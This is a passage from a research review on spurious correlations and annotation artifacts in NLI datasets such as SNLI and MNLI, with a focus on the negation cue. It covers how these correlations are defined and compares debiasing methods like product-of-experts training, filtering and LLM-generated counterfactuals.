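A model that depended entirely on cues in the hypothesis would ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote premises to test whether models do this. They selected SNLI examples that were likely to contain cues, because a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled them correctly. They then changed each premise so that a different label became correct, and kept the hypothesis the same. In one example, a girl leads an ox through a green field in the premise and rides it in a desert in the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

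A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the edit. An ordinary RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SNLI usually changed its answer to the correct one. Each figure below comes from 50 edited pairs.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

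Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a good hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might ignore the premise, not proof that they do. The table supports this, though one cell is an exception to their statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. When a new premise changed a hypothesis from neutral to entailed, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time. The sample was only 50 pairs, but the true figure is unlikely to be above 56%. RoBERTa may have treated added details in the hypothesis as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed them. Such pairs may also be harder, since the premise has to support every detail.

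On average, RoBERTa was right on 73% of the edited pairs, compared with 91% of SNLI's ordinary test pairs, so cues may still have had some influence. The bag-of-words model, which also saw both sentences, got only 16% right. A second set of 300 edited examples, in which RoBERTa had to judge whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely, gave similar results (75% and 76%, where guessing would give 50%).

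The 90% and 78% in the bottom row are weaker evidence about negation than they appear. Few SNLI hypotheses contain a negation, so only a handful of the 100 edited contradictions can have had one. RoBERTa overrode whatever cues the hypotheses in these 100 examples contained, but the word "not" was rarely among them.

Results are less favourable on MNLI, where negation is common. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise is unrelated to the hypothesis, so the label should become neutral. A manual check of 50 MNLI pairs confirmed that the model's original answer was wrong for all of them after the replacement.

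Fine-tuned BERT changed its answer in 74.6% of cases and RoBERTa in 73.4%. Across 12 models, the figure ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. On RTE, the small NLI task in GLUE, models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. The hypothesis alone is much less predictive of the label in RTE, but reading comprehension models also changed their answers almost every time, even on datasets where one part of the input is highly predictive. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the strength of a cue in the data is a poor indicator of whether a model relies on it.

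In five of the six model families tested on MNLI, the large version did worse than the small one, keeping its original answer more often when the premise was replaced with a random one. Bandel and colleagues, however, had found that larger models depend less on word overlap. The two findings are compatible because random premises share few words with the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relied on word overlap could score almost perfectly on their test.

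Some of the unchanged answers may come from models that do read the premise. MNLI contains hardly any pairs of unrelated sentences, so a model has little chance to learn that they count as neutral. A model that read both sentences but called every unrelated pair a contradiction would change all its original entailments and keep all its original contradictions, and so score about 50%. Separate results for the two labels would help to distinguish this mistake from a real dependence on the hypothesis, and separate results for hypotheses with and without "not" would show how much of that dependence comes from negation.

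## When is such a correlation spurious?

Researchers broadly agree that a model shouldn't answer "contradiction" just because a hypothesis contains "not", but they disagree about whether the correlation between "not" and contradiction is a fault in the dataset. An example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) is useful for comparing the arguments. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time".

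In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal definition in only 4%. More common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it doesn't generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or isn't one that a person would use (18%). The rule that "not" means contradiction meets only some of these criteria. It fails on new data, but the word is relevant to the task, and any human reader of the example would use it.

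### The argument that every word cue is spurious

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label:

p(label | word) = 1 / number of labels.

Gardner and colleagues argue that language understanding is a problem of this kind, because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its parts combine. "Amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that "amazing" is more common in favourable reviews and that a practical review classifier should use this. They are concerned with tests of understanding, where such a correlation lets a model skip combining the words.

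By this standard, all three labels should be equally likely if we know only that the hypothesis about the differential contains "not". A reader has to combine "not" with "grow" and with the premise to reach "contradiction". In MNLI, hypotheses containing "not" are disproportionately labelled "contradiction", so the correlation is spurious whatever its cause.

Gardner and colleagues model a biased annotator as a writer who discards some of the examples that pair a word with an unexpected label. The model extends easily to this case. Suppose that workers would naturally write 300 hypotheses with "not", 100 for each label, but discard half of those that aren't contradictions. That leaves 100 contradictions among 200 hypotheses, or 50%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the result of many kinds of bias, not that people actually write this way.

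More data from the same workers would leave the 50% unchanged, but the z-statistic grows with the square root of the number of occurrences. In the two-label version of the model, a writer who discards half of the unexpected examples produces a label rate of 67%, which reaches a z of 5 after 225 occurrences. A writer who discards only a tenth produces a rate of 52.6%, which needs about 9,000 occurrences to reach the same z. A large enough dataset will therefore reveal even slight habits. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole dataset, although the same people had written both. Hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ, so the correlation will remain if most people negate the premise when they need a false sentence.

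Gardner and colleagues also tested whether weak correlations affect models. They gave single-word inputs to a copy of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that other researchers had fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words, which included ordinary words such as "there" and "to", raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. But a model given only one word has no better evidence to use, so the result is weak evidence of how it treats that word in a full sentence, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge.

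### Correlations that need no biased annotator

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that words correlate with labels in almost any natural text. The argument uses a small grammar that generates reviews, labeled by sentiment, from three parts: a subject ("the pizza"), a verb that may be negated ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective ("great" or "disappointing").

In an invented set of 200 such reviews, 95 of the 100 positive reviews say that something "is great" and 5 that it "isn't disappointing". Of the 100 negative ones, 80 say "is disappointing" and 20 say "isn't great". So 80% of the reviews with negation are negative and 83% of those with "great" are positive, although nobody has discarded any reviews.

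Making negation equally common in both groups would remove the first correlation. If 20 reviews in each group contained a negation, "isn't" would no longer predict the label, but 80% of the reviews with "great" would still be positive. Both correlations disappear only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. In ordinary English, at most about 30% of sentences do. A richer grammar would add more such conditions, so Eisenstein concludes that natural data will hardly ever meet Gardner and colleagues' standard.

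Eisenstein contrasts that standard with counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when one changes something that shouldn't matter. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" shouldn't change a predicted sentiment. Eisenstein applies the same idea to correct labels, and shows that neither property implies the other:

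- A word can predict the label even though changing it never changes the label. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment of the sentence as it was.
- A word can fail to predict the label even though changing it always changes the label. In the perfectly balanced set of reviews, "isn't" is equally common with both labels, yet removing the negation reverses every review that contains one.

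In the example from Joshi and colleagues, "not" predicts the label in the dataset, and deleting it changes the label of this pair. The correlation is therefore not spurious in the causal sense, even if workers' habits have made it stronger. Eisenstein would concentrate on removing correlations like the one between "pizza" and praise. These are the most likely to fail in other datasets, because people's tastes and the frequency of words vary between datasets, while the meaning of "not" stays the same.

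Of Hossain and colleagues' negated MNLI hypotheses, 47.6% were contradictions, which supports the claim that some correlation between negation and contradiction arises without bias. This casts doubt on the statement in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) that the correlation is absent from text written under more natural conditions. A correlation can also follow from the source material. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) points out that "favorite" is a strong cue for "neutral" in SNLI, probably because a photo caption rarely says what someone's favourite thing is.

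Eisenstein's criteria don't explain why researchers worry more about "not" than about "great", since both words predict the label and changing either can reverse it. Perhaps they think a word should bear directly on only a few kinds of label. "Great" fits that description because it mainly expresses sentiment, but "not" can reverse the meaning of almost any statement. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations requires knowledge of the task.

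### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of features that researchers call spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other name. Others are necessary but not sufficient to determine the label, such as "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow." Nobody can label the premise-hypothesis pair without knowing whether "not" is there, but the label also depends on the premise, and the same hypothesis would follow from a premise that the differential is fixed.

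They define the distinction with two probabilities borrowed from research on causation:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

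A feature's spuriousness is 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. Under this definition, almost every word is somewhat spurious, as Gardner and colleagues argue, but only features with a low probability of necessity are irrelevant.

To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had RoBERTa replace the feature with other words, then labelled the new examples themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had added to MNLI hypotheses. These figures come from only 20 examples, so the true value for negation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94. However, 0.8 is close to Hossain and colleagues' finding that about three quarters of the negations in MNLI's contradictions are important.

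The low sufficiency of negation is less certain. The 47.6% contradiction rate after adding "not" isn't a direct estimate, because some of the original pairs may already have been contradictions, but it suggests that the sufficiency is well above zero. Both probabilities are also averages over very different sentences. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the premise says that a woman was happy, and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks that something "will not work". The contradiction comes from "angrily", so it doesn't depend on "not".

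Erasing a necessary feature removes information needed to choose the label. Without the "not", the hypothesis about the differential could have been "will soon grow" or "will never grow", which need different labels. Joshi and colleagues tested the same point inside RoBERTa. They trained a simple classifier to detect a feature from the network's internal representation of a sentence pair, removed the information the classifier had used, and repeated this hundreds of times. Removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on pairs where overlap points to the wrong label. Removing negation also lowered accuracy eventually, but removing the exclamation marks had little effect. Overlap was harder to remove than punctuation, so removing it may have destroyed more unrelated information.

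Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial task in which no such doubt arises. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers. In one version, the label depends only on whether the first two numbers are the same, so the presence of a 2 is irrelevant. In the other, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reverses the label, much as "not" can reverse a statement. They trained small networks on data in which the 2 predicted the label to varying degrees. As the correlation weakened, the irrelevant 2 became harder to detect in the network's internal representation, but the necessary 2 remained easy to detect even with no correlation. Finding that a model represents negation internally is therefore not evidence that it uses a shortcut.

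### What replaces the "not"?

Ravuru and Srivastava still treat any dependence between a pattern and a label as an artifact. They call negation logically independent of whether one sentence entails another, but make an exception for opinion words in reviews, which they regard as what the sentiment task measures. Eisenstein would reject the first claim, as would Joshi and colleagues, and Gardner and colleagues would reject the exception.

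Researchers disagree over negation partly because they change different things. Joshi and colleagues replace "not" with another word and let the meaning change, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model rewrite the example to remove the pattern but keep the label. "The differential will not grow" could become "The differential will stay the same", which still contradicts the premise. The label depends on the meaning of "not", which other words can express, so a model that understood both hypotheses would give the same answer.

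After such rewrites, BERT's probability for the associated label fell for nine of ten patterns in MNLI, including negation in the hypothesis and a pattern based on hypothesis length, while RoBERTa's fell for six. Neither model depended on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that combination is strongly associated with contradiction. Of 100 rewrites checked manually, 94 kept the correct label. But a rewrite can change more than the intended pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns at once, so the drops may overstate the effect of any one pattern.

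### The argument against removing every cue

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) extends Gardner and colleagues' argument. Its example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word is a cue. But a model can still memorise the pairs of words, and it may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

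A dataset could balance "not" and "grow" separately while "not grow" still correlated with the contradiction label. Balancing pairs would leave three-word cues, and so on. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would make the labels independent of the texts, leaving a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones.

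Serrano and colleagues found signs of this problem in real data. They reweighted SNLI examples to spread each of 3,866 common words more evenly across the labels. The average distance between a word's label rates and one third fell from 5.7 to 4.0 points. But for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, the distance from the overall label rates rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. It also rose in QNLI and QQP. Some of the increase may be noise, because most pairs are rare and unequal weights make their label rates less stable.

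Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing all correlations would be undesirable. Much of what people communicate is unstated, so readers rely on defaults, such as the assumption that someone who receives a gift is happy. These defaults sometimes fail, but a reader without them would understand less. But Schwartz and Stanovsky don't want models to use social stereotypes as defaults.

This is a better defence of world knowledge than of the negation cue. A default helps when information is missing, but an NLI model always has the premise, so it doesn't need to guess from "not". Defaults can also make a model overconfident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 a sentence saying that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film had turned out differently than expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film, but the model classified it as positive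 with 99.99% confidence. They suggest that models should be able to decline to answer in such cases.

### How the four cues compare

Joshi and colleagues' distinction is the most useful for sorting the cues because it depends on how a word affects the correct label, not only on how often the two occur together. The negation figures below are the shares of negations that Hossain and colleagues classed as important.

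| Cue | Does changing it change the correct label? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not by itself | Mostly irrelevant |
| Negation | 76% of the time in MNLI contradictions, 37% in SST-2, under 3% in QQP and QNLI | Necessary but not sufficient in MNLI and SST-2, nearly irrelevant in QQP and QNLI |
| Quantifiers | Often in MNLI, but nobody seems to have measured how often | Necessary but not sufficient |
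| Reflexives in CoLA | Only if it affects whether the pronoun has a matching antecedent | Relevant through structure |

Of the four cues, sentence length comes closest to being purely spurious. A writer can add an empty phrase to a hypothesis without changing whether it follows from the premise. Length can correlate with something relevant, such as the amount of detail in a hypothesis, but in that case the label depends on the detail rather than the number of words.

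Negation falls into different categories in different datasets. Even within MNLI, only 22% of the negations in entailment examples are important, so "not" is far less necessary for entailment than for contradiction.

Quantifiers are necessary for determining the label because swapping one for another can reverse it, as with "Some shops were open" and "No shops were open". But "some" isn't sufficient for entailment, because "Some senators resigned" doesn't follow from a premise about how twelve senators voted.

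A reflexive pronoun has to match something else in the sentence. "Bo loves themselves" is unacceptable, but it becomes acceptable if "themselves" is replaced with "himself" or "Mary". "Bo loves himself" stays acceptable if "himself" is replaced with "Mary", so the reflexive is necessary for the first sentence's label but not for the second's. Counting reflexives doesn't distinguish these cases, and nobody appears to have estimated either probability for CoLA.

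### Where the positions disagree in practice

The dispute is partly about wording. Joshi and colleagues take Gardner and colleagues to mean that a model shouldn't rely on a single feature in any way. But a competency problem can contain necessary features. In the balanced reviews, for example, the definition requires only that "not" be uninformative by itself, and a model still has to use the word in combination with others.

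The positions differ on what the label rate of "not" should be in a dataset such as MNLI. Under Gardner and colleagues' standard, each label should account for one third of the examples containing "not". If negating ordinary hypotheses produces contradictions about 48% of the time, meeting that standard would remove part of negation's real effect on the label as well as the effect of the workers' habits. Eisenstein would want a reason for singling out "not" from other informative words. Joshi and colleagues expect balanced data to help models learn rare combinations, such as double negation, but they don't expect it to make models equally accurate with and without the cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky would instead collect more examples that contain negation, sarcasm, humour or metaphor. Serrano and colleagues accept the strict standard for NLI and duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively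 uncontroversial, but don't extend it to every language task.

The definition of "spurious" also determines how to test a model. Testers can change an irrelevant feature, such as padding, and expect the same answer. When the feature is necessary, as "not" is, they have to keep it and rewrite the premise until it entails the hypothesis, but the new wording may introduce other difficulties.

Joshi and colleagues tested one RoBERTa model on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap. On HANS, its accuracy was 43.7 points lower for pairs without entailment than for pairs with it. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the gap was only 3.5 points. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so much of the larger gap may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

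## Can the cues be removed?

Researchers have tried to weaken the cues by collecting examples differently, changing finished datasets, and changing how models learn from them. On MNLI, the better methods raise BERT's accuracy on the hard test items by three or four points with little change in its ordinary score. Few of these experiments score negation separately, so there is much less evidence about it, and nobody seems to have tried to repair a reflexive cue in CoLA.

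### Collecting examples differently

MNLI's workers often negated the premise because they had to write a false sentence. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, avoided that step by building NLI examples from existing questions and answers. The question "Who called Taylor?" and the answer "Liz" become the hypothesis "Liz called Taylor", and the passage the question is about becomes the premise. The example is labelled an entailment if the answer is correct and a non-entailment if it is wrong. They trained a neural network on about 100,000 conversions that crowd workers wrote or corrected, and used it to turn five question-answering datasets into more than 500,000 NLI examples.

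They then looked for artifacts in 2,000 pairs based on multiple-choice questions about film plots. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, so only the answer could contain a cue to the label. Length had little or no correlation with the label, and no negation word was among the five words with the highest PMI for non-entailment. The top word was a quantifier, "all", but this may be due to chance in a sample of this size. The sample is also too small to reveal a weak cue, since a word that occurs in 40 pairs would need a label rate of about 66% to stand out from chance.

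The method also lowers label quality. In crowd workers' ratings, about a fifth of the hypotheses made from wrong answers were not judged unlikely to be true. The method also can't separate MNLI's contradictions from its neutral pairs, because the passage may either contradict a wrong answer or merely fail to support it.

For Adversarial NLI, writers instead tried to fool the best models of the time, so cues those models relied on were of little use to the writers. Other patterns appeared, such as contradictions that are longer on average than the other hypotheses.

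### Filtering and adding examples

The crudest way to repair a finished dataset is to delete the examples that a cue-based classifier gets right. He, Zha and Wang tried this on MNLI in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019). An ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI when trained on the full training set. Its score fell to 65.5% when they removed the training pairs that a hypothesis-only BERT could solve, and to 51.7% when they instead removed those that a simple model of word overlap, negation and length could solve.

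Part of the damage comes from having less data, but the deletion also reverses the cue, because high word overlap predicts non-entailment if only the counter-examples remain. BERT seems to have learned this reversed cue in the second case. On the HANS pairs with the same words in both sentences, its F1 rose from 7.8 to 66.0 for non-entailment and fell from 67.2 to 10.0 for entailment.

A gentler filter stops when the correlation is gone. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues build up a new dataset in batches, using the z-statistic:

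1. For the examples accepted so far, compute z for each feature with each label. The features are single words, pairs of words, the length of the hypothesis and its ratio to that of the premise, word overlap, and the answer of a hypothesis-only BERT.
2. List the features with the highest z for each label.
3. In the next batch, reject every example that combines a listed feature with the label it favours, and accept the rest.
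4. Update the z values and go on to the next batch.

If "nobody" is currently correlated with contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions that contain the word but still accepts entailments that contain it. Once the correlation has weakened, "nobody" is no longer on the list.

To replace the rejected examples, Wu and colleagues generated new ones with GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. They discarded those whose labels received low confidence from a RoBERTa model trained on the original data. The first generator had learned the cues along with the task. The cue filter would have removed about 85% of its output after training on SNLI, and adding that output unfiltered would have strengthened the correlations. They therefore trained the generator further to avoid the patterns that the cue filter rejects.

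The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI and on two repaired versions, each about twice as large. The hard items are those that fastText couldn't label correctly from the hypothesis alone.

| Training data | MNLI, all items | MNLI, hard items | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered new examples | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original plus filtered new examples | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |

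Filtering the original as well gives the best results on hard items and on HANS, but it lowers overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Since hard items make up slightly less than half of the test set, accuracy on the easy ones must have dropped by about four points, from 91% to 87%. The version that keeps the original intact avoids most of this loss, though some of its gain may come from having more data.

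Stronger models benefit less. The version with the intact original raised the large RoBERTa's accuracy on hard items from 85.4% to 85.7% and made no difference for the largest ALBERT. Both models had already scored higher on these items than the repaired BERT.

The gains are smaller still outside NLI. Wang and colleagues searched SST-2 for shortcut words such as "sitcom", hid them during training, and tested the model on product reviews. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen products and fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics. Hiding words would also be a poor remedy for cues that the model needs, such as negation.

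### Training against a biased model

Another group of methods leaves the dataset alone and changes what the model gains from each example. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, call their version a product of experts, and He and colleagues call theirs residual fitting. The two teams worked at the same time and arrived at the same basic loss:

1. Train a biased model that can use only the cues, for instance by showing it the hypothesis without the premise. Then freeze it.
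2. For each training example, multiply the probability p that the main model gives each label by the probability b from the biased model, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

p̂(label) = p(label) × b(label) / Σₖ p(k) × b(k).

3. Adjust only the main model, so as to reduce the loss of the combination on the correct label y:

loss = −log p̂(y) = −log p(y) − log b(y) + log Σₖ p(k) × b(k).

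4. Throw the biased model away and use the main model alone.

The first term of the loss is the ordinary training loss, and the second is constant because the biased model is frozen. The third is large when both models assign high probability to the same labels, so it penalises the main model for repeating predictions that can be made from the cue alone.

The hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts the premise "A person is sleeping" but follows from the premise "Everyone is awake". Suppose the biased model, which sees only the hypothesis, gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the untrained main model gives each label one third. The main model computes a score for each label, then converts the scores to probabilities. A training step raises the correct label's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability and lowers each other label's score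 in proportion to that label's probability.

| | Ordinary training | With the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| "A person is sleeping" (contradiction): loss | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| – push towards "contradiction" | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| "Everyone is awake" (entailment): loss | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| – push towards "entailment" | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The contradiction now changes the main model about a seventh as much as before, and the counter-example changes it more. If 90% of hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, as the biased model predicts, the effects cancel out. Among 100 such hypotheses, the 90 contradictions raise the score for "contradiction" by 90 × 0.1 = 9 units, and the other ten lower it by 10 × 0.9 = 9. In ordinary training, the contradictions would raise it by 60 and the others would lower it by about 3. The word alone no longer pushes the main model towards "contradiction", so the model has to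 use the premise.

The main model learns nothing from an example that the biased model solves with certainty, and learns as it would in ordinary training when the biased model favors no label. Clark and colleagues note that this effectively leaves the main model with less data to learn from, because training no longer pushes it to find a better way to solve the easy examples.

### Gains, losses and side effects

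He et al. trained BERT on MNLI with three biased models. They scored it on MNLI, the negation test in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", and the HANS pairs that contain the same words in a different order.

| Biased model | MNLI accuracy | Negation test: F1 for entailment | HANS: F1 for non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| BERT with only the hypothesis | 84.3 | 7.3 | 79.8 |
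| Unordered words of both sentences | 82.1 | 17.9 | 75.2 |
| Word overlap, negation words and difference in length | 81.7 | 4.3 | 70.9 |

The last biased model is the only one with an explicit feature for negation, yet it helped least on the negation test. This is probably due as much to the test as to the method, since He and colleagues also suspect that the added phrase affects models in ways unrelated to the cue.

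The first biased model never sees the premise, so it can't detect word overlap, and removing that cue can't explain the 72-point gain in the HANS column. He and colleagues trained the repaired BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four, and Bandel and colleagues later found that longer training by itself makes BERT rely less on overlap. Scores on these pairs also vary widely between copies of the same model.

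Other results are more modest. Clark and colleagues used a biased model based on word overlap to raise BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9%, but its MNLI score fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. Weighting each example by 1 − b(y) did better on both datasets (69.2% and 83.5%). In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a product of experts raised accuracy on MNLI's hard items from 75.9% to 77.5%. Combining it with their generated data gave 80.0% on the hard items and 85.4% on all items.

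Multiplying the probabilities is strictly correct only if, among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to everything else in the example. Bayes' rule then gives

p(label | example) ∝ p(label | rest of the example) × p(label | cue) / p(label),

and with balanced labels the last factor makes no difference. Negation probably violates the condition. A worker who makes a contradiction by adding "not" also tends to copy the rest of the premise, so among contradictions "not" will go with high word overlap.

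Clark and colleagues tested this case by adding an artificial cue to MNLI, along with a second marker that showed when the cue was unreliable. Where it was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the biased one. Used alone, the main model gave the label suggested by the cue a probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model, so it had learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. A variant that learns how far to trust the biased model on each example raised the figure to 34.5%.

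These methods require knowing which cue to give the biased model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes that requirement by using a weak model that takes the whole example as input, assuming it will learn the easiest patterns first. According to Wu and colleagues, this version reached 77.6% on MNLI's hard items, about the same as with a hypothesis-only model. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) combines several biased models and applies the loss to QQP as well as MNLI. Handling several cues at once has proved difficult. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) tried it with three, and Wu and colleagues cite its finding that a method often fixes only the bias it was designed for.

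In the recent paper *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew trained a small ELECTRA network on SNLI and gave less weight to examples on which a hypothesis-only model was confident. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the paper's title, the method reweights examples and doesn't multiply the models' probabilities. The weights depend on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether or not it is right, so entailments containing "nobody", which go against the cue, lose as much weight as contradictions containing it, which support the cue.

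Mathew's figures are also hard to reconcile. The weights of 0.3 for "Nobody is sleeping" and 2.8 for an example without a cue differ by a factor of nine, but with three labels the formula allows a factor of at most about five. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Mathew reports that the repaired model still had trouble with negation.

### Does the cue disappear from the model?

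A model may stop giving the biased answer but still encode the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a simple classifier to detect from BERT's internal representation whether a hypothesis contained one of 27 negation words, or whether all of its words occurred in the premise. Debiasing made this easier, although they had expected successful debiasing to make it harder. For word overlap, the classifier was right 88.8% of the time with an ordinary BERT and 93.6% with the debiased version that did best on the HANS counter-examples.

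*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found that every debiasing method it tested, except its own, made the cues easier to extract. The tests covered several cues on MNLI and SNLI, and negation words on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

For negation, this finding is less worrying than it sounds, because Joshi and colleagues found evidence that models represent necessary features even without a shortcut. The training method may also contribute, since the main model must detect the cue to learn to compensate for the biased model. The finding shows that these methods do not work by making a model unable to detect the cue, so further training on data with the old correlation could bring the shortcut back, though none of these experiments tested that.

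### Counterfactuals written by language models

By 2025, language models could write the counter-examples that a dataset lacks. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes started from the 20 word pairs most typical of each label in SNLI, such as "nobody is" for contradiction. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of 14,631 training examples containing these pairs, changing as little as possible, so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. In one example, the premise describes two boys jumping on a trampoline, and the hypothesis says that they are outside. Adding "inside" to the premise changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Román Jaimes kept only the rewrites that both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted.

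Román Jaimes then took a small ELECTRA model already trained on SNLI and trained it for three more rounds. Each round used the 14,631 originals, their rewritten counterparts and a new sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples. The main measure was consistency, the share of original and rewritten pairs for which the model labels both versions correctly. A model that ignores the premise scores 0, because the two versions have the same hypothesis but different labels.

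| | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Trained on originals and rewrites only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| With fresh ordinary examples in each round | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary examples prevented most of the loss without reducing the gain. The 17.5-point gain is large, but the 468 test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the network may have partly learned how GPT-5 mini edits a premise. A test with premises written by people would be more convincing.

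The rewriting also leaves part of the cue in place. Every contradiction becomes an entailment and every entailment a contradiction, so the share of examples with "nobody is" that are labeled contradiction drops from 100% to 50% rather than to a third, and none are neutral. Neutral examples make up only a sixth of the combined originals and rewrites, which could teach a model to avoid that label.

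### Further pretraining on negation

A different kind of remedy is to teach a model what negation does before it sees the biased dataset. Rezaei and Blanco trained some models to recognise the real next sentence, using about 6.4 million pairs of neighbouring sentences collected from Wikipedia, half of them with a negation in the second sentence. They used rules to add or remove "not", "n't" or "never" at the main verb of the second sentence, and 96 of the 100 results they checked were correct. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" goes with "It didn't display any images" but not with the altered "It displayed some images". Training stopped after at most a million pairs, when more data no longer helped.

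The clearest improvement was on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation and about edited versions of those passages. The smaller RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 57.3%, and the share of questions it answered correctly for every version of a passage rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. For the large RoBERTa, that share rose from 29.6% to 34.0%.

The results are mixed on the pairs to which Hossain and colleagues added "not". The table gives accuracy with and without the extra pretraining, after the usual fine-tuning in both cases.

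| | MNLI, ordinary pairs | MNLI, negated pairs | RTE, negated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 → 84.5 | 63.5 → 65.0 | 52.7 → 74.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 → 86.1 | 67.5 → 67.7 | 53.4 → 78.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.8 → 87.9 | 67.1 → 66.5 | 58.7 → 78.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 84.7 → 87.2 |

Three of the four models gained at least 20 points on RTE, but none gained more than 1.5 on MNLI. Changes on SNLI's negated pairs were also small, between −0.6 and +2.7 points. The amount of fine-tuning may explain the difference. RTE has few training examples, so a model relies heavily on what it learned beforehand. MNLI and SNLI have hundreds of thousands, in which "not" is still associated with the contradiction label. Combining the extra pretraining with a repaired version of MNLI would test this explanation.

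## Do large language models still fall for these cues?

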